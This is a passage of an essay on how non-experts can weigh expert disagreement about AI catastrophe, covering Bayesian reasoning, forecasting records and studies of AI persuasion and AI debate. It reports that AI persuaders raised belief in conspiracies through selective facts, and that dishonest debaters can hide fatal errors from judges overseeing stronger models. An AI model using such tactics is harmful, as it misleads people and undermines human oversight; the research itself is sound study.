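Goldman's main example of a sign that one expert knows more is dialectical superiority, where one expert rebuts all the evidence the other offers and the other never rebuts hers. The novice can't tell whether the rebuttals are any good. But a likely explanation of the pattern is that the first expert has more information or better methods, so Goldman thinks the novice may reasonably treat the pattern as a sign of greater expertise, though not a conclusive one.

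Quick, smooth answers are a much weaker sign. They may show that an expert has already considered the objections, but debaters and witnesses can also learn to sound well informed. Goldman warns that such "stylistic polish" does not indicate expertise. He cites Scott Brewer, who points out that an expert's manner is an especially bad guide when people will pay for a convincing manner, as they did in the days of the sophists and still do in court.

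Dialectical superiority is hard to find in the AI dispute because both sides have replies to nearly everything. When one side leaves an argument unanswered, it may be by choice. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor decided not to answer Alexander point by point, and a novice who counted that as a defeat would have misread it.

Knowing more about AI risk is also weak evidence of being right about it. Goldman separates a field's primary questions, the ones its researchers most want to answer, from secondary questions about what evidence exists and what leading researchers make of it. A debate mostly tests people on the secondary questions. Doctors who know the evidence well are usually better at the primary questions too, because they learn from whether their patients recover. Nobody has built a superintelligence yet, so a researcher could know every argument about it and still be wrong, without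 having had a chance to find out.

### When being convinced is not evidence

Scott Alexander raises a more basic worry in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. He describes reading *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory by Immanuel Velikovsky, and finding it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which were so devastating that he couldn't believe he had been fooled, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, which made him feel silly for having doubted Velikovsky. This went on for several more rounds.

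Reading other crackpots changed Alexander's mind. Each traced the story of Noah's Flood to a different cause: the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation or a meteor strike. These theories contradicted each other, yet all seemed practically proven. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history, and decided to believe the archaeology professors without trying to judge the arguments himself.

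He defends this with Bayes' rule. If false arguments sound just as convincing to him as true ones, the likelihood ratio is 1, so "argument convincingness provides no evidence either way" and he should keep his original credence.

Most arguers are probably somewhat more convincing when they are right. Suppose you give a claim a 10% chance, which is odds of 1 to 9, and then someone convinces you of it. If they had a 60% chance of convincing you were the claim true and a 20% chance were it false, the likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3, so your odds should become 3 to 9, a credence of 25%. A brilliant arguer might have had a 90% chance if the claim were true and 80% if it were false. The ratio is then only 1.125, which raises your credence to about 11%.

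| | Convinces you if right | Convinces you if wrong | Credence if convinced | Credence if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary arguer | 60% | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| Brilliant arguer | 90% | 80% | 11% | 5% |

The brilliant arguer is better at defending true claims than the ordinary one, but you learn much less when the brilliant arguer convinces you. Two independent convincing arguments from people like the ordinary arguer would raise your confidence in a claim from 10% to 50%, while you would need about 19 from people like the brilliant one. You learn more when the brilliant arguer fails to convince you, because that rarely happens when they are right.

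Nobody knows exactly how easily false arguments convince them, but Alexander's reading suggests a way to estimate it. If you find four incompatible theories convincing, at least three of the theories that convinced you are false. A reader could try this on AI by reading MIRI's *The Problem* and, a week later, *AI as Normal Technology*. Someone who expects extinction after the first and expects people to stay in control after the second has been convinced of at least one falsehood, and should give less weight to how convincing each one felt.

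#### The cost of refusing to listen

Someone who ignores all arguments keeps whatever they already believe. If two such people start with credences of 1% and 50% in an AI catastrophe, they will stay there, although they can't both be well calibrated. Their starting points may depend on little more than who their friends are.

Alexander writes that most people protect themselves by rejecting whatever sounds "weird", and that what sounds weird depends on who they spend time with. In some circles, it is weird to say that astrology doesn't work. Extinction by AI sounds weird to many people, but among friends like Carlsmith's, who were heavily selected for concern about it, saying there is nothing to worry about might sound weirder.

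A law student who commented on the essay gave an example that supports Alexander's caution. While researching the history of eugenics, the student had found very convincing legal and scientific arguments for compulsory sterilisation. Pierce Butler was the only US Supreme Court justice to vote against it in *Buck v. Bell*, and he gave no reasons. The student wondered whether Butler had just been lucky. If Butler ignored the arguments, he was right only because he already held the right view.

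Alexander applies the rule mainly to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He also says he is glad that some people never learn to ignore arguments, because only they can discover that something basic is wrong. His fallback of trusting the professors works better for ancient history than for AI, where winners of the same Turing Award disagree.

So ignoring every argument about AI risk would be too drastic unless true arguments are no more convincing than false ones. Several experiments have measured the difference.

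### Are true claims more persuasive?

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each person then discussed it with an AI model instructed to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

Alexander's premise was about right on average in the first experiment, in which 1,092 people talked to a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief in a conspiracy theory rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the AI argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when the AI argued against it. The difference between the two shifts could easily be due to chance. People rated the arguments for the conspiracies as slightly stronger, at 4.1 out of 5 compared with 3.8 for the arguments against them.

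About 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with only 7% when it argued for the theory. That is a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, so people who changed their minds that much had some reason to think the AI had led them towards the truth. Part of the difference may be because people started at 55 on average, which left more room on the scale to fall than to rise.

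The AI could mislead people without telling many lies. In the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 10.7 points. A persuader can pick suggestive facts and leave out the context, so checking an argument's facts one by one is not enough. But honesty did help. When Costello and colleagues told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate information, it raised belief in the conspiracies by about 4.6 points when arguing for them and lowered it by 11 when arguing against them. Sometimes it set out to defend a theory but argued against it after collecting the facts.

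In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues studied politics, where the conclusions are opinions but people can often check the supporting claims. 76,977 British adults talked to AI models about 707 issues, and the researchers checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

The models were most persuasive when their messages contained many factual claims. Telling them to focus on facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than just telling them to persuade, but it also made them less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. Selecting the replies that a second model predicted would be most persuasive also made some models more persuasive and slightly less accurate.

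The false claims were probably a by-product, because one model that was told to make things up made more false claims but was no more persuasive. People seem to respond to the number of apparent facts, and they can't check those facts during a conversation. This is a reason to be wary of anyone, human or AI, who answers a question about AI risk with many statistics.

Among models with the same chat training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. So a persuasive arguer may know more or may just be trying harder to persuade, and a listener can't easily tell which.

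These persuaders were all AI models, and humans may be different. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that true positions had an advantage only among people who were already confident, and that the advantage was larger for human persuaders than for AI. It may be larger for humans because people find it hard to argue well for something they believe is false. If so, the finding doesn't help much in judging disagreements about AI risk, because Soares and LeCun both seem to believe what they say, and whichever of them is wrong wouldn't have that difficulty.

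### Hearing both sides

Readers of the AI dispute can hear from both camps. Researchers have tested whether hearing both sides helps a judge pick the right answer, mostly with AIs doing the arguing, because they want to learn how people could supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AIs argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge choose between them. They hoped that telling a convincing lie would be harder than refuting one.

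Early results were mixed. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues let AI debaters quote from a text that the judges couldn't see, and human judges reached up to 88% accuracy. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that when AI judges could already see everything relevant, as in mathematics and coding problems, debate was often no better than letting the judge answer alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests that debate helped in experiments like Khan's partly by giving judges evidence, rather than by making them better at checking arguments.

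#### Two persuaders against one

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong views. They recruited 68 judges, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus and half of whom doubted it, to assess claims such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers. In others, one copy argued for a single answer, which was right about half the time. The judges could ask questions in both formats.

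Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison as part of a study of 507 people, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They used newer AI debaters and obscure scientific and technological topics, and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic.

| | Judges' accuracy before | Judges' accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
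| Rahman and colleagues, two opposed persuaders | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, one persuader | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, two opposed persuaders | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, one persuader | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In both studies, people became more accurate after hearing two sides but not after hearing one. The improvements were modest. In the newer study, where guessing would have given 50% accuracy, the people who heard a debate happened to start out less accurate than those who heard one persuader, so they had more room to improve. In the COVID-19 study, debate had a clear advantage over a single persuader among people who accepted the consensus, but the advantage was small and statistically uncertain among people who doubted it.

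The results from Rahman and colleagues also provide a measured likelihood ratio to compare with the invented ones. When a lone persuader argued against a judge's first answer, it won the judge over 74.7% of the time if it was right and 50.7% of the time if it was wrong. The ratio is about 1.5, which would raise a credence from 10% to 14%. Because the judges' first answers were usually right, the persuaders talked them out of a right answer in 71 sessions and out of a wrong one in 62. Those judges would have done slightly better if they had followed Alexander's advice and ignored the persuader.

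Carro and colleagues also combined verdicts that several people had given separately. Giving more weight to confident verdicts, this raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate in a group did not improve accuracy. A reader who wants friends to help judge a debate about AI risk might therefore ask for their verdicts before anyone discusses it.

#### Checking the critic

Debate did not help AI judges as reliably as it helped people. In Carro and colleagues' study, it raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90% but lowered that of the small model Gemma-3-4B from 72% to 48%. Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for such mixed results. In their study, one AI model proposed answers to coding and logic puzzles, another criticised or endorsed them, and a weaker model judged them.

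The critic helped in three of the five combinations of models tested. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. One of these judges checked 67–82% of the correct verdicts under review without a critic, but only 16–31% with one.

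Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, and both conditions failed together, so the experiment can't show which matters more. The result still fits Goldman's distinction, because the judges that benefited could evaluate the argument directly, while the others treated what the critic said as testimony.

The critic's first message provided all of the benefit. In the three combinations where debate helped, adding rebuttals left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged. Rebuttals may matter more in the AI dispute, where nobody can test whether a criticism is correct. But the finding supports the earlier advice to check one early reply carefully before reading many late ones.

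In all these experiments, the researchers knew the right answer, and the judges had to choose between one true and one false option. The AI dispute is harder to judge because there are several positions, and all of them could be partly wrong.

### Errors that nobody can find

Debate can help a weak judge by narrowing a dispute. In one version of the 2018 proposal, the first debater splits a claim into smaller claims, the second picks one to attack, and they repeat this until the judge can settle the remaining disagreement. An argument about whether a large change to a program is safe might narrow to which version of a software library is installed. In Goldman's terms, the debaters would have replaced an esoteric question with an exoteric one.

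In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a serious problem with debate after testing it with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false and that there must be a mistake somewhere, but be unable to say where.

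Suppose an argument has 100 steps, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. The honest debater has to attack one step, and 99 times out of 100 will choose a true one. The judge then sees the dishonest debater defend that step successfully, which is also what the judge would see if all 100 steps were true.

Sincere people can accidentally produce arguments whose mistakes are hard to find, so a reader who can't find a mistake in a long argument about AI has only weak evidence that there isn't one. A reader with a strong independent reason to reject the conclusion can reasonably reply, "I don't know which step is wrong, but one of them must be." Without such a reason, the reply gives no grounds for doubting the argument, because anyone could give it to any argument, including a correct one.

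#### Making the arguer find the mistake

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes new rules that shift the burden of proof. One debater, the prover, makes an argument and splits it into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability. The prover must then pick a claim whose probability is wrong, say whether it is too high or too low, and argue about that claim next. If the prover can't find one, the estimator wins.

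In the example with 100 steps, the estimator no longer has to find the false step. It can express some doubt about every step, and if the prover doesn't know which steps are true either, the prover can't reliably show that any particular doubt is unreasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computing power than the prover.

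The drawback is that some correct arguments lose too. If a conclusion depends delicately on many claims, a little doubt about each is enough to undermine it, even if all the claims are true. An honest prover therefore needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion still holds when the probabilities of its claims change slightly. A programmer, for example, could run enough tests to show that the code is probably sound, even if any single test is weak evidence.

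The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made the main theorem wrong. Three other researchers found the mistake, corrected it and joined the paper as authors.

The theorem is about idealised debaters, but its stability requirement is useful for judging arguments about AI risk. An estimate that multiplies the probabilities of six premises, like Carlsmith's, is unstable in this sense, so it should not be relied on much by itself. A researcher on either side could make a stronger case by finding several independent arguments for the same conclusion, so that doubts about one step would not undermine the others.

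### What an audience vote shows

On 22 June 2023, Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark debated Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. It was a Munk Debate, a Canadian event where the audience votes before and after, and the side that gains votes wins. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023) describes the debate.

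Before the debate, 67% of the audience thought AI posed an existential threat and 33% did not. An unusually high 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers asked for votes by email. Early figures put support for the motion at 61%, which the organisers later corrected to 64%. LeCun and Mitchell therefore won by gaining about three percentage points.

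Nobody outside the organisation seems to know how many people replied. If 500 people from a much larger audience replied, chance alone could have moved the result by about four percentage points in either direction. People who answer such emails also may not be typical of the audience.

Even a more reliable vote would have been weak evidence, because it would partly have measured debating skill. Suppose the more skilled side wins 90% of its debates when it is right and 70% when it is wrong. Someone who starts out 50% confident that this side is right should rise only to 56% if it wins, but fall to 25% if it loses. A reader would need to know beforehand which pair were the better debaters to learn much from the Munk result.

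The vote also combined different opinions. LeCun thought people could build superintelligence and would make it safe, while Mitchell thought it was a long way off. Someone who voted for their side could have agreed with either.

Von Wendt, who is concerned about AI risk, thought that Bengio and Tegmark had far stronger arguments but that LeCun and Mitchell came across well. One reader replied that LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points. Yet this reader had moved towards Bengio's view, mostly because the reader already knew and agreed with all of LeCun and Mitchell's points. This was sensible, since an argument that someone has already taken into account should not change their mind again, however well a debater puts it.

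## Judging researchers by agreement, interests and track record

Readers who can't judge the arguments about AI risk can still look into the people who make them. Goldman suggests checking how many other experts agree with each side, what credentials each expert holds, what each stands to gain, and how often each has been right before. These facts are usually easy to find, but it is harder to know how much they should change a reader's mind.

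### Counting experts

When two experts disagree, counting how many others in the field side with each can mislead, because some may have adopted someone else's opinion. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Once you know the guru's opinion, hearing it from a thousand followers gives you no more evidence that it is true, even if the guru is usually right.

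A second expert's agreement is informative only if they are more likely to agree with the first expert when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Someone who copies the first expert only 40% of the time, but as often on false claims as on true ones, adds nothing, just like someone who always copies.

Suppose a reader gives a claim a 20% chance. An expert then endorses it, and this expert would do so 60% of the time if the claim were true and 30% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the reader's credence rises to 33%. Then a second expert agrees:

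| Second expert | Chance of agreeing if the claim is true | Chance of agreeing if it is false | Reader's credence after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind follower | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| Follower who copies 80% of the time | 80% | 80% | 33% |
| Colleague who checks the first expert's reasons | 80% | 50% | 44% |
| Independent expert of the same quality | 60% | 30% | 50% |

So experts don't have to work in isolation for their agreement to count. Goldman gives the example of someone who listens to a colleague's reasons, thinks of objections the colleague missed, and finds that the objections fail.

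Christiano did something like this with MIRI's case in his long conversations with Soares. He never came to agree with Soares but is still alarmed, and his alarm is better evidence than the alarm of someone who read MIRI's book and found it convincing. On the sceptical side, Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons for calm are mostly different from LeCun's, so their views also count as separate evidence from his.

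Some published estimates already take other people's opinions into account, as Hinton's 10% seems to. A reader who averages that 10% with the estimates of his less worried colleagues would count those colleagues twice.

#### A large panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a large panel of computer scientists, economists and technologists every month, and asks superforecasters and members of the public the same questions. It describes the project in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In May and June 2026 the institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert's answer depended heavily on how fast AI progresses, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026):

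| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work.

Neither camp has a majority by these medians. A 10% chance of mass death is not a very low risk, but it is far from MIRI's expectation of extinction. The experts also answered a slightly different question from the one the camps disagree about. Most of humanity could survive a catastrophe of this size, so the experts would presumably give extinction a lower probability. A takeover that killed few people would not count as such a catastrophe.

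The panellists don't form their opinions independently either, since they follow the same news and probably read many of the same commentators. Goldman adds that a small group's opinion can outweigh a larger group's if its members are more reliable and rely less on each other for their views. He would not tell a novice to believe creationists over evolutionary biologists even if there were more creationists.

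### Credentials

Goldman treats a credential as a kind of agreement. A university awards a doctorate when its examiners are satisfied that the candidate has mastered the methods and facts they consider basic. This works well for dentistry but badly for superintelligence, because researchers have not agreed on the basic methods and facts of that subject.

Some philosophers suggest ranking experts by their credentials, with a doctorate above a master's degree, an active researcher above someone who only has a doctorate, and the winner of a major prize near the top. In the AI dispute, Hinton, Bengio and LeCun would all rank near the top, but they disagree two to one, and that split is very little evidence among people who have worked on the same ideas for decades.

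Their prize also covers only part of the question. It certifies that they know how to build neural networks, which should make them good judges of what such networks can learn. But whether a company would notice its AI deceiving it is partly a question about security, and whether governments would react in time is a question about politics. The philosopher Neil Levy discusses "epistemic trespassing" in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024). Experts trespass when they rely on their own judgment to settle a question in someone else's field. LeCun does this when he predicts that proper safety standards will keep AI safe, as does Soares when he predicts how governments will respond, and so do the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor when they predict how quickly hospitals will change.

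It therefore makes sense to trust a credential only for the part of the argument it covers. Nobody has credentials for every premise in a list like Carlsmith's, so a reader could give more weight to machine learning researchers on whether alignment is difficult, and to economists on whether companies will want to deploy the systems he describes.

Experts with excellent credentials have disagreed on large questions before. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts had fundamentally different views of how the Cold War was going (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He went on to score experts' predictions and is now chief scientist at the Forecasting Research Institute.

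### Interests

Goldman thinks that if two people contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, a novice should trust the other. He also cites a 1999 comparison by Friedberg and colleagues of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, but only 5% of those funded by drug companies did. Some of the difference could be innocent, because companies may fund studies of their most promising drugs.

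In the AI dispute, both sides have something to gain:

- LeCun runs an AI company, which strict regulation could hurt.
- Yudkowsky and Soares work for a non-profit whose supporters believe the danger is real, and they have a book to sell.
- Narayanan and Kapoor are known for the view that AI is a normal technology, and would lose some of their reputation if they abandoned it.
- Many safety researchers depend on a few funders who are themselves worried. Open Philanthropy paid for the 2023 study and helped choose its concerned participants.
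- AI companies have interests on both sides. A warning can make a product sound powerful, but it can also lead a government to restrict it.

Belonging to a group may matter more than money, and it is harder to see from outside. If everyone in a field has the same bias, a novice who asks for a second opinion will hear that bias again. Carlsmith's worry about his friends is a candid example from the side concerned about AI risk. Academics whose colleagues find talk of extinction embarrassing could have the opposite bias.

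Levy doubts that a novice can weigh such interests against each other. People who deny climate change point out that climate scientists need grants, and they are right that scientists sometimes put funding and prestige before truth. Levy doesn't think the two sides' incentives are equally bad, but someone who is sincerely unsure whom to trust would struggle to show the difference.

A statement that goes against the speaker's interests is easier to use as evidence of sincerity. Christiano warns of an AI takeover while sitting on OpenAI's board, and OpenAI gains little from his warnings. Soares has reportedly not added to his retirement savings in a decade, and he is unlikely to have done that to sell books. Such behaviour is good evidence that they mean what they say, but sincere people can still be biased or mistaken.

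### What the tournament scores show

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. Novices often can't judge an expert's claim when it is made, but he argues that time can make it easy to check. Few people can work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, novices can infer that the astronomer knows something, without learning any astronomy.

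In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the first results from its 2022 tournament. By then, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four measures of AI progress:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
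| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. If we treat each group as a single forecaster, the four likelihood ratios in the experts' favour are between 2.2 and 3.7, and their product is about 65. A reader who had thought the two groups equally likely to understand AI progress would then be 98% confident in the experts.

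That would be a mistake, because the four results are not independent. Anyone who underestimated how quickly language models would improve was likely to predict all four wrongly. If they count as little more than one result, with a ratio of about 3, the reader's confidence should rise only to 75%.

Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts answering within their own fields. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The experts may have lost their advantage on questions about other technologies. In 2024, for example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Specialists may tend to expect fast progress in whatever they study, and the AI specialists happened to study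 a field that did progress fast.

The participants did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. So for short-range questions, a group's median is usually a better guide than the forecast of its most impressive member.

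None of this shows who is right about catastrophe. The institute compared people's short-run accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were not clearly more concerned or more sceptical than the rest. However, many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or things that change slowly, so they did little to separate good forecasters from average ones. The next large batch of questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

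One pattern in the tournament's forecasts looks bad for the concerned side. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), who ran the tournament, report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people who strongly believed in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. The researchers suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when nobody can soon prove them wrong.

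A more charitable explanation is that these participants honestly expected AI to look safe until it is powerful enough to win, which would lead to the same forecasts. But Karger and colleagues also found that they overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk would be, and the organisers could check that prediction at once. Perhaps the participants had spent too much time among people who agreed with them.

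### A bet between two concerned researchers

In early 2022, Christiano and Yudkowsky had also forecast whether an AI would be able to win gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records that he put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. They didn't bet money. Christiano proposed that Yudkowsky should get one "bit" of credit if he won, since a bit represents a doubling and 16% is twice 8%.

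Someone who thought the two men equally likely to be the better guide to AI progress should become 67% confident in Yudkowsky if an AI won gold. If no AI did, the likelihood ratio would be only 92/84, so that person should become 52% confident in Christiano. Both men thought a gold medal unlikely, so they could learn very little if it didn't happen. One reader of the post objected and wanted them to find an event that Yudkowsky considered more likely than not.

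In July 2025 OpenAI and Google both announced that experimental language models had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, just enough for gold. OpenAI's model scored 35 points out of 42, and three former medallists graded each of its proofs, according to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*. Even the OpenAI researcher who announced the result had underestimated how fast AI would progress. In 2021 this researcher predicted that AI would score 30% on the MATH benchmark by July 2025, and thought everyone else was too optimistic.

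How much credit Yudkowsky deserves depends on which of Christiano's forecasts we use. In a comment on a prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano wrote that he had said "<4%" early in the conversation, then moved to 8% after looking at actual problems and the scores needed for a medal. He wanted to settle the bet by whether an AI built before the olympiad could win gold. Using 4% would give Yudkowsky two bits of credit instead of one. Using 8% is fairer, because people should be free to improve a forecast before they commit to it.

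Christiano had also written in advance that he would see a gold medal as significant evidence that powerful AI could arrive sooner, and that it might raise his probability of AI transforming the world by 2040 from 25% to 40%. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues, by contrast, that the result provided little evidence about progress, because the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything AI had managed.

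These two reactions are compatible. The medal is useful for judging forecasts made in 2022, when nobody knew that AI would be able to solve such problems by 2025. People who followed AI mathematics already knew this by the summer of 2025, so they learned little from the medal. Epoch AI's point does mean that luck played a part, since a competition with two very hard problems might have produced no gold medal.

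The result of the bet doesn't directly favour concerned researchers over sceptical ones. Yudkowsky and Christiano are both alarmed about AI risk, and they disagreed about the speed of progress. A sceptic who expected fast progress and safe systems would have won the same bet.

### How far the experts have moved

The expert panel's members have changed their views slightly since 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that repeated a question from summer 2025. The question was how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale devised by Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture.

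| Average level expected | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, halving the gap between them. This looks like a sensible correction, because the superforecasters had underestimated AI by more than the experts had in the 2022 tournament. On one question, they expected faster progress than the experts did. The median superforecaster predicted that AI would complete software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, with an 80% success rate, in 2028, while the median expert said 2030.

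Most people barely changed their forecasts, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one level. The change was also in how important people expected AI to be, which is different from how dangerous. In the same survey, 58% of experts and 70% of superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive.

The panel also expected artificial general intelligence later than many people in AI do. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that it existed, and expected this to happen around 2050 if it happened at all. The experts were predicting the panel's future opinion, which is not quite the same as predicting the technology. Such questions can be confusing. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanked the institute for revising its launch report after a reader explained an error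 about how one of them was framed.

These dates may be too late. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached 33% by the time the Forecasting Research Institute published the forecasts in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. One commenter pointed out that the set had only 15 problems and that GPT-5.2 had solved five, two more than earlier models had solved between them. Even so, experts who had underestimated AI in 2022 were doing it again three years later. Progress will probably be faster than the median expert expects.

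The panel's latest forecasts, made in June and July 2026, are about AI's benefits. The median expert predicted that if AI progress is rapid, advanced economies will be growing at 5% a year in 2050, more than double their recent rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* also reports that the median expert gave a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10%. So even when these experts imagine AI that can match the best humans at nearly everything, they expect something more like Narayanan and Kapoor's bottlenecks than the explosion in *AI 2027*.

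AI systems are now building up track records too. In November 2026, Alexander wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions. This is further evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting, which had held up until the summer. Alexander says researchers still need to learn how AI forecasters' success declines on less traditional questions, such as what would happen if some other event happened first. Whether a catastrophe will happen by 2100 is far from a traditional question, so a novice who asked an AI forecaster who is right about AI risk would get an answer with the same weakness as a superforecaster's.

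### Can novices use these signs at all?

Levy's main objection is that novices need expertise to apply Goldman's tests, and if they had it, they would not need the tests. He agrees that reliable experts tend to have better credentials and records. But for example, to know whether agreement among experts counts as evidence, a novice has to know whether they are independent enough. Scientists rely on each other constantly, and a biologist is right to trust the theory of evolution without having checked all of it. Only someone who knows the field can tell when such trust has gone too far.

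Track records have a similar problem. If your car stops well after a mechanic replaces the brake pads, you know the mechanic can replace brake pads, but not whether you needed new ones. Experts also sometimes disagree about past results. Researchers have linked the 2008 recession to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths, but other evidence suggests that total deaths tend to fall in a recession.

Levy adds that a clear and easily understood track record usually ends the dispute, so the disputes that last are the ones that track records have failed to settle. He concludes that people mostly use these signs to extend the trust they already have. Someone who trusts MIRI will be impressed by the people MIRI respects, and someone who trusts LeCun will be impressed by different people.

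This objection is serious and applies to much of the AI dispute. Soares sees the attack on Hugging Face as a warning that came true, while LeCun sees it as the result of a badly built sandbox, so a novice can't simply add it to either side's record.

Goldman's eclipse example suggests part of a reply. A novice can check whether an AI scored enough points for a gold medal without understanding neural networks, and can calculate the likelihood ratio without expertise if forecasters have published probabilities. Levy could rightly answer that it still takes judgment to know whether mathematics medals have anything to do with AI takeover. That limits what a novice can learn from the medals, but the novice can still learn something from the record.

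His point about lasting disputes is also weaker when the dispute is recent. Researchers have been arguing about evolution for more than 150 years, so they have had time to take in any easy evidence. Many forecasts about AI are only now coming due, and some of the results have already changed forecasters' views. In 2022, superforecasters thought AI was very unlikely to win an olympiad gold by 2025. Three years later, their successors on the panel were raising their forecasts faster than the experts were. The remaining dispute is mostly about danger, where there are few results to check forecasts against.

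### What each sign is worth

Agreement among researchers is weak evidence. Enough well-informed people are on each side that a reader should be suspicious of any estimate near 0% or 100%, but the number on each side can't show much more, because so many of them depend on the same sources. Credentials help a reader exclude people who know nothing about AI, but not choose among the rest, who include both Hinton and LeCun. Interests are a reason to discount reassurance from people who sell AI and alarm from people who raise money to prevent harm from it. These discounts partly cancel out, and a statement against the speaker's interests deserves more attention than one that serves them.

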